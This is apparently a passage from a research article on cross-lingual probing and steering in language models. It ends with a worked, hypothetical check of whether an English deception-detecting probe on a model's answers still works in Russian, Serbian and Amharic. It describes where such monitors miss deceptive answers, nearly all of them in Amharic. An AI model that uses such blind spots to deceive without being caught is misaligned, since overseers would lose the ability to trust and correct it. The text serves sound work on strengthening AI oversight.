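*The Score Is Not the Structure* studied subject–verb agreement in XGLM-1.7B and used the same directions to test both reading and steering. Its probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic failed even on sentences in their own language, and these four are among the five languages that differ most from the rest. Leaving them out weakened the correlation between transfer and the distance between languages from −0.66 to −0.47. But it also removed most of the large distances, which would weaken a correlation anyway, so we can't tell from these data how much of the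 original trend came from faulty probes.

For the steering test, the study took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. It measured the model's preference as

margin = log P(correct sentence) − log P(incorrect sentence)

It then added the direction from one language's probe to the model's activations while the model read another language, and compared the change in the margin with the average change from random directions of the same size. A language's own direction raised the margin by 6.21 more than random directions did, which makes the correct sentence about 500 times more probable relative to the incorrect one. Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85 on average, a factor of about 17, and did better than random directions in 223 of the 272 ordered pairs of languages.

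So agreement directions work in other languages, but less than half as strongly by this measure. A steering strength tuned on English might therefore be too weak in other languages. On average, even the directions from the four failed probes steered other languages better than random directions did, so a probe can apparently be too inaccurate to classify sentences and still give a roughly correct steering direction.

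Steering didn't clearly get weaker as languages became less alike. A test that treated all 272 pairs as independent found a significant trend (p = 0.0006), but each language occurs in 32 of the pairs, so one unusual language can affect many of them. The trend was not significant when the test shuffled the 17 languages instead of the pairs (p = 0.155). With only 17 languages, the test could have missed a modest trend.

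Nyoma found the reverse combination, a direction that could be read but not used for steering. The direction was the average difference between lies and honest answers, and adding it to Qwen2.5-1.5B never made the model give a plausible false answer on the eight facts tested. At high strength, the model produced nonsense, such as "Harmony" as the answer to a question about Mercury. Subtracting the direction from lies never restored the truth. Steering failed in English, so there was no effect that could carry over to other languages.

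The method for finding a direction also matters. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested how well directions make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Directions taken from probes scored 95.7% for English but 9.0% for Greek and 14.5% for Arabic. Directions found by subtracting one average activation from another scored over 90% for 19 of the 32 languages. Anyone who tested only the probe directions would wrongly conclude that steering towards Greek hardly works. The averaging method is also a natural choice for subtler properties. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used directions for metaphor and other figures of speech from one language in another, and reports that the part of these directions shared by several languages affects the model's writing.

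*The Score Is Not the Structure* also gives a reason to test the probe or the steering itself rather than rely on a similarity score. In another experiment, the study trained small English models to make their representations of 627 sentences resemble the brain activity of people who read them. In the smallest model, CKA between the model and the brain recordings rose from 0.10 to 0.34, with a maximum attainable score of about 0.54. But when the study shuffled the recordings, so that each sentence was paired with the recording for a different one, the same training still raised CKA to 0.31. Across three model sizes, shuffled or random targets reproduced 83–92% of the score. Training on the real recordings also did not measurably improve the models' grammar.

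A high baseline is predictable when one of the two sets has been reduced to a limited number of dimensions. The study found that CKA between two unrelated targets with k dimensions and n sentences is about k/n, which is 128/627 or 0.20 here. Comparisons between languages need a baseline too. An engineer who trains a model to represent Serbian more like English, hoping that English monitors will then work in Serbian, should compare the increase in similarity with the increase after training on mismatched sentences. Checking whether the monitors catch more in Serbian is a better test than measuring similarity.

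### Checking a monitor made with English text

Someone who wants to rely on an English monitor in other languages can check it in five steps:

1. Choose the languages, and include at least one that people rarely write online.
2. Build a parallel test set, with the same cases in every language.
3. Measure the miss rate in each language at the English threshold.
4. Set a new threshold for each language and measure the miss rate again.
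5. Test whether changing what the monitor reads has the same effect on the model in each language.

Suppose a company has a probe that scores each of its model's answers from 0 to 1 for deception and flags those above 0.60. In English, it misses 10% of deceptive answers and flags 5% of honest ones. The company wants to use it in Russian, Serbian and Amharic, and most of its Serbian users write in Cyrillic.

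The test includes Amharic, which has its own script, because results from Russian and Serbian alone could be misleadingly good. Detection can still work in a language where the model performs poorly. On the questions about capitals, the models that Datta and colleagues tested were 66% less accurate in Urdu than in English, but the AUROC of detectors trained and tested on Urdu was only about a tenth lower. The company has to measure detection in Amharic directly because it can't predict the result from the model's general ability.

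The test set contains 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers in English, their prompts, and translations of all of them. The honest answers cover the same topics as the deceptive ones, and some come from role-play in which the model stays truthful. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), for example, used a language model to translate questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic, then translated the French and Amharic back into English to check the meaning. A manual review found 96% of the translations accurate. Native speakers can catch errors that this method misses, such as an accurate but unnatural sentence.

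Translated answers have another weakness, which is that the model didn't write them in Serbian or Amharic. The company should therefore also collect some answers that the model writes in those languages, and have people label them. If users mix languages, as Hinglish speakers do, the company also needs a separate sample of mixed text.

The company then runs the probe on the test set. Imagine these results:

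| Language | Missed at the English threshold | Honest answers flagged at the English threshold | New threshold | Missed at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.60 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Russian | 40 of 200 (20%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 0.55 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Serbian | 90 of 200 (45%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0.42 | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Amharic | 182 of 200 (91%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 0.58 | 178 of 200 (89%) |

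At the English threshold, the probe misses nearly half of the deceptive answers in Serbian. It also flags fewer honest answers than in English, which suggests that all the Serbian scores are lower. AUROC wouldn't show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if every score falls by 0.2.

To set the new thresholds, the company takes a separate sample of honest answers in each language and finds the score that only 5% of them exceed. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) gives the general formula, for detectors of hidden marks in AI-written text:

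τ_L(α) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of unmarked texts in language L

Here α, the acceptable rate of false alarms, is 0.05, and honest answers take the place of unmarked texts. Instead setting one threshold for the pooled texts of all languages would be simpler, but it would allow more false alarms in some languages and fewer in others.

Thresholds can differ widely between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied systems that act on a model's decision only if the model is confident enough. To keep errors within 5%, the threshold had to range from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. The study used confidence scores, but a probe's scores can shift in the same way.

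The new threshold fixes most of the problem in Serbian, where the miss rate falls from 45% to 18%. It barely helps in Amharic, where deceptive and honest answers get nearly the same scores. No threshold separates them, and the probe catches only 11% of the deceptive answers while flagging 5% of the honest ones. These estimates also have a margin of error. If 10 of 200 honest answers exceed a threshold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%, so a company that needs a precise false alarm rate will need more texts.

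For the causal check, the company removes the probe's direction from the model's activations while the model answers prompts that usually lead it to deceive. Suppose this reduces deceptive answers from 80% to 45% in English and from 80% to 50% in Serbian, while removing a random direction leaves the rate at 78% in both languages. The direction then contributes to deception in Serbian about as much as in English. If the rate in Amharic falls only to 77%, the model evidently doesn't depend on this direction when it deceives in Amharic.

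A probe that fails the causal check can still be a useful detector, as long as the signal it picks up remains correlated with deception. But the company would have less reason to expect the probe to work on new kinds of prompt, and no reason to use its direction for steering.

For Amharic, the company should train a probe on Amharic answers. If that probe works, the model encodes the information in a way the English probe can't detect, as with the Urdu answers about capitals. If it fails too, the company can try other layers, or translate Amharic questions into English before they reach the model. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* reports that translating inputs reduces the gaps between languages. The monitor would then work in English again, but it could miss anything the translation changed or left out.
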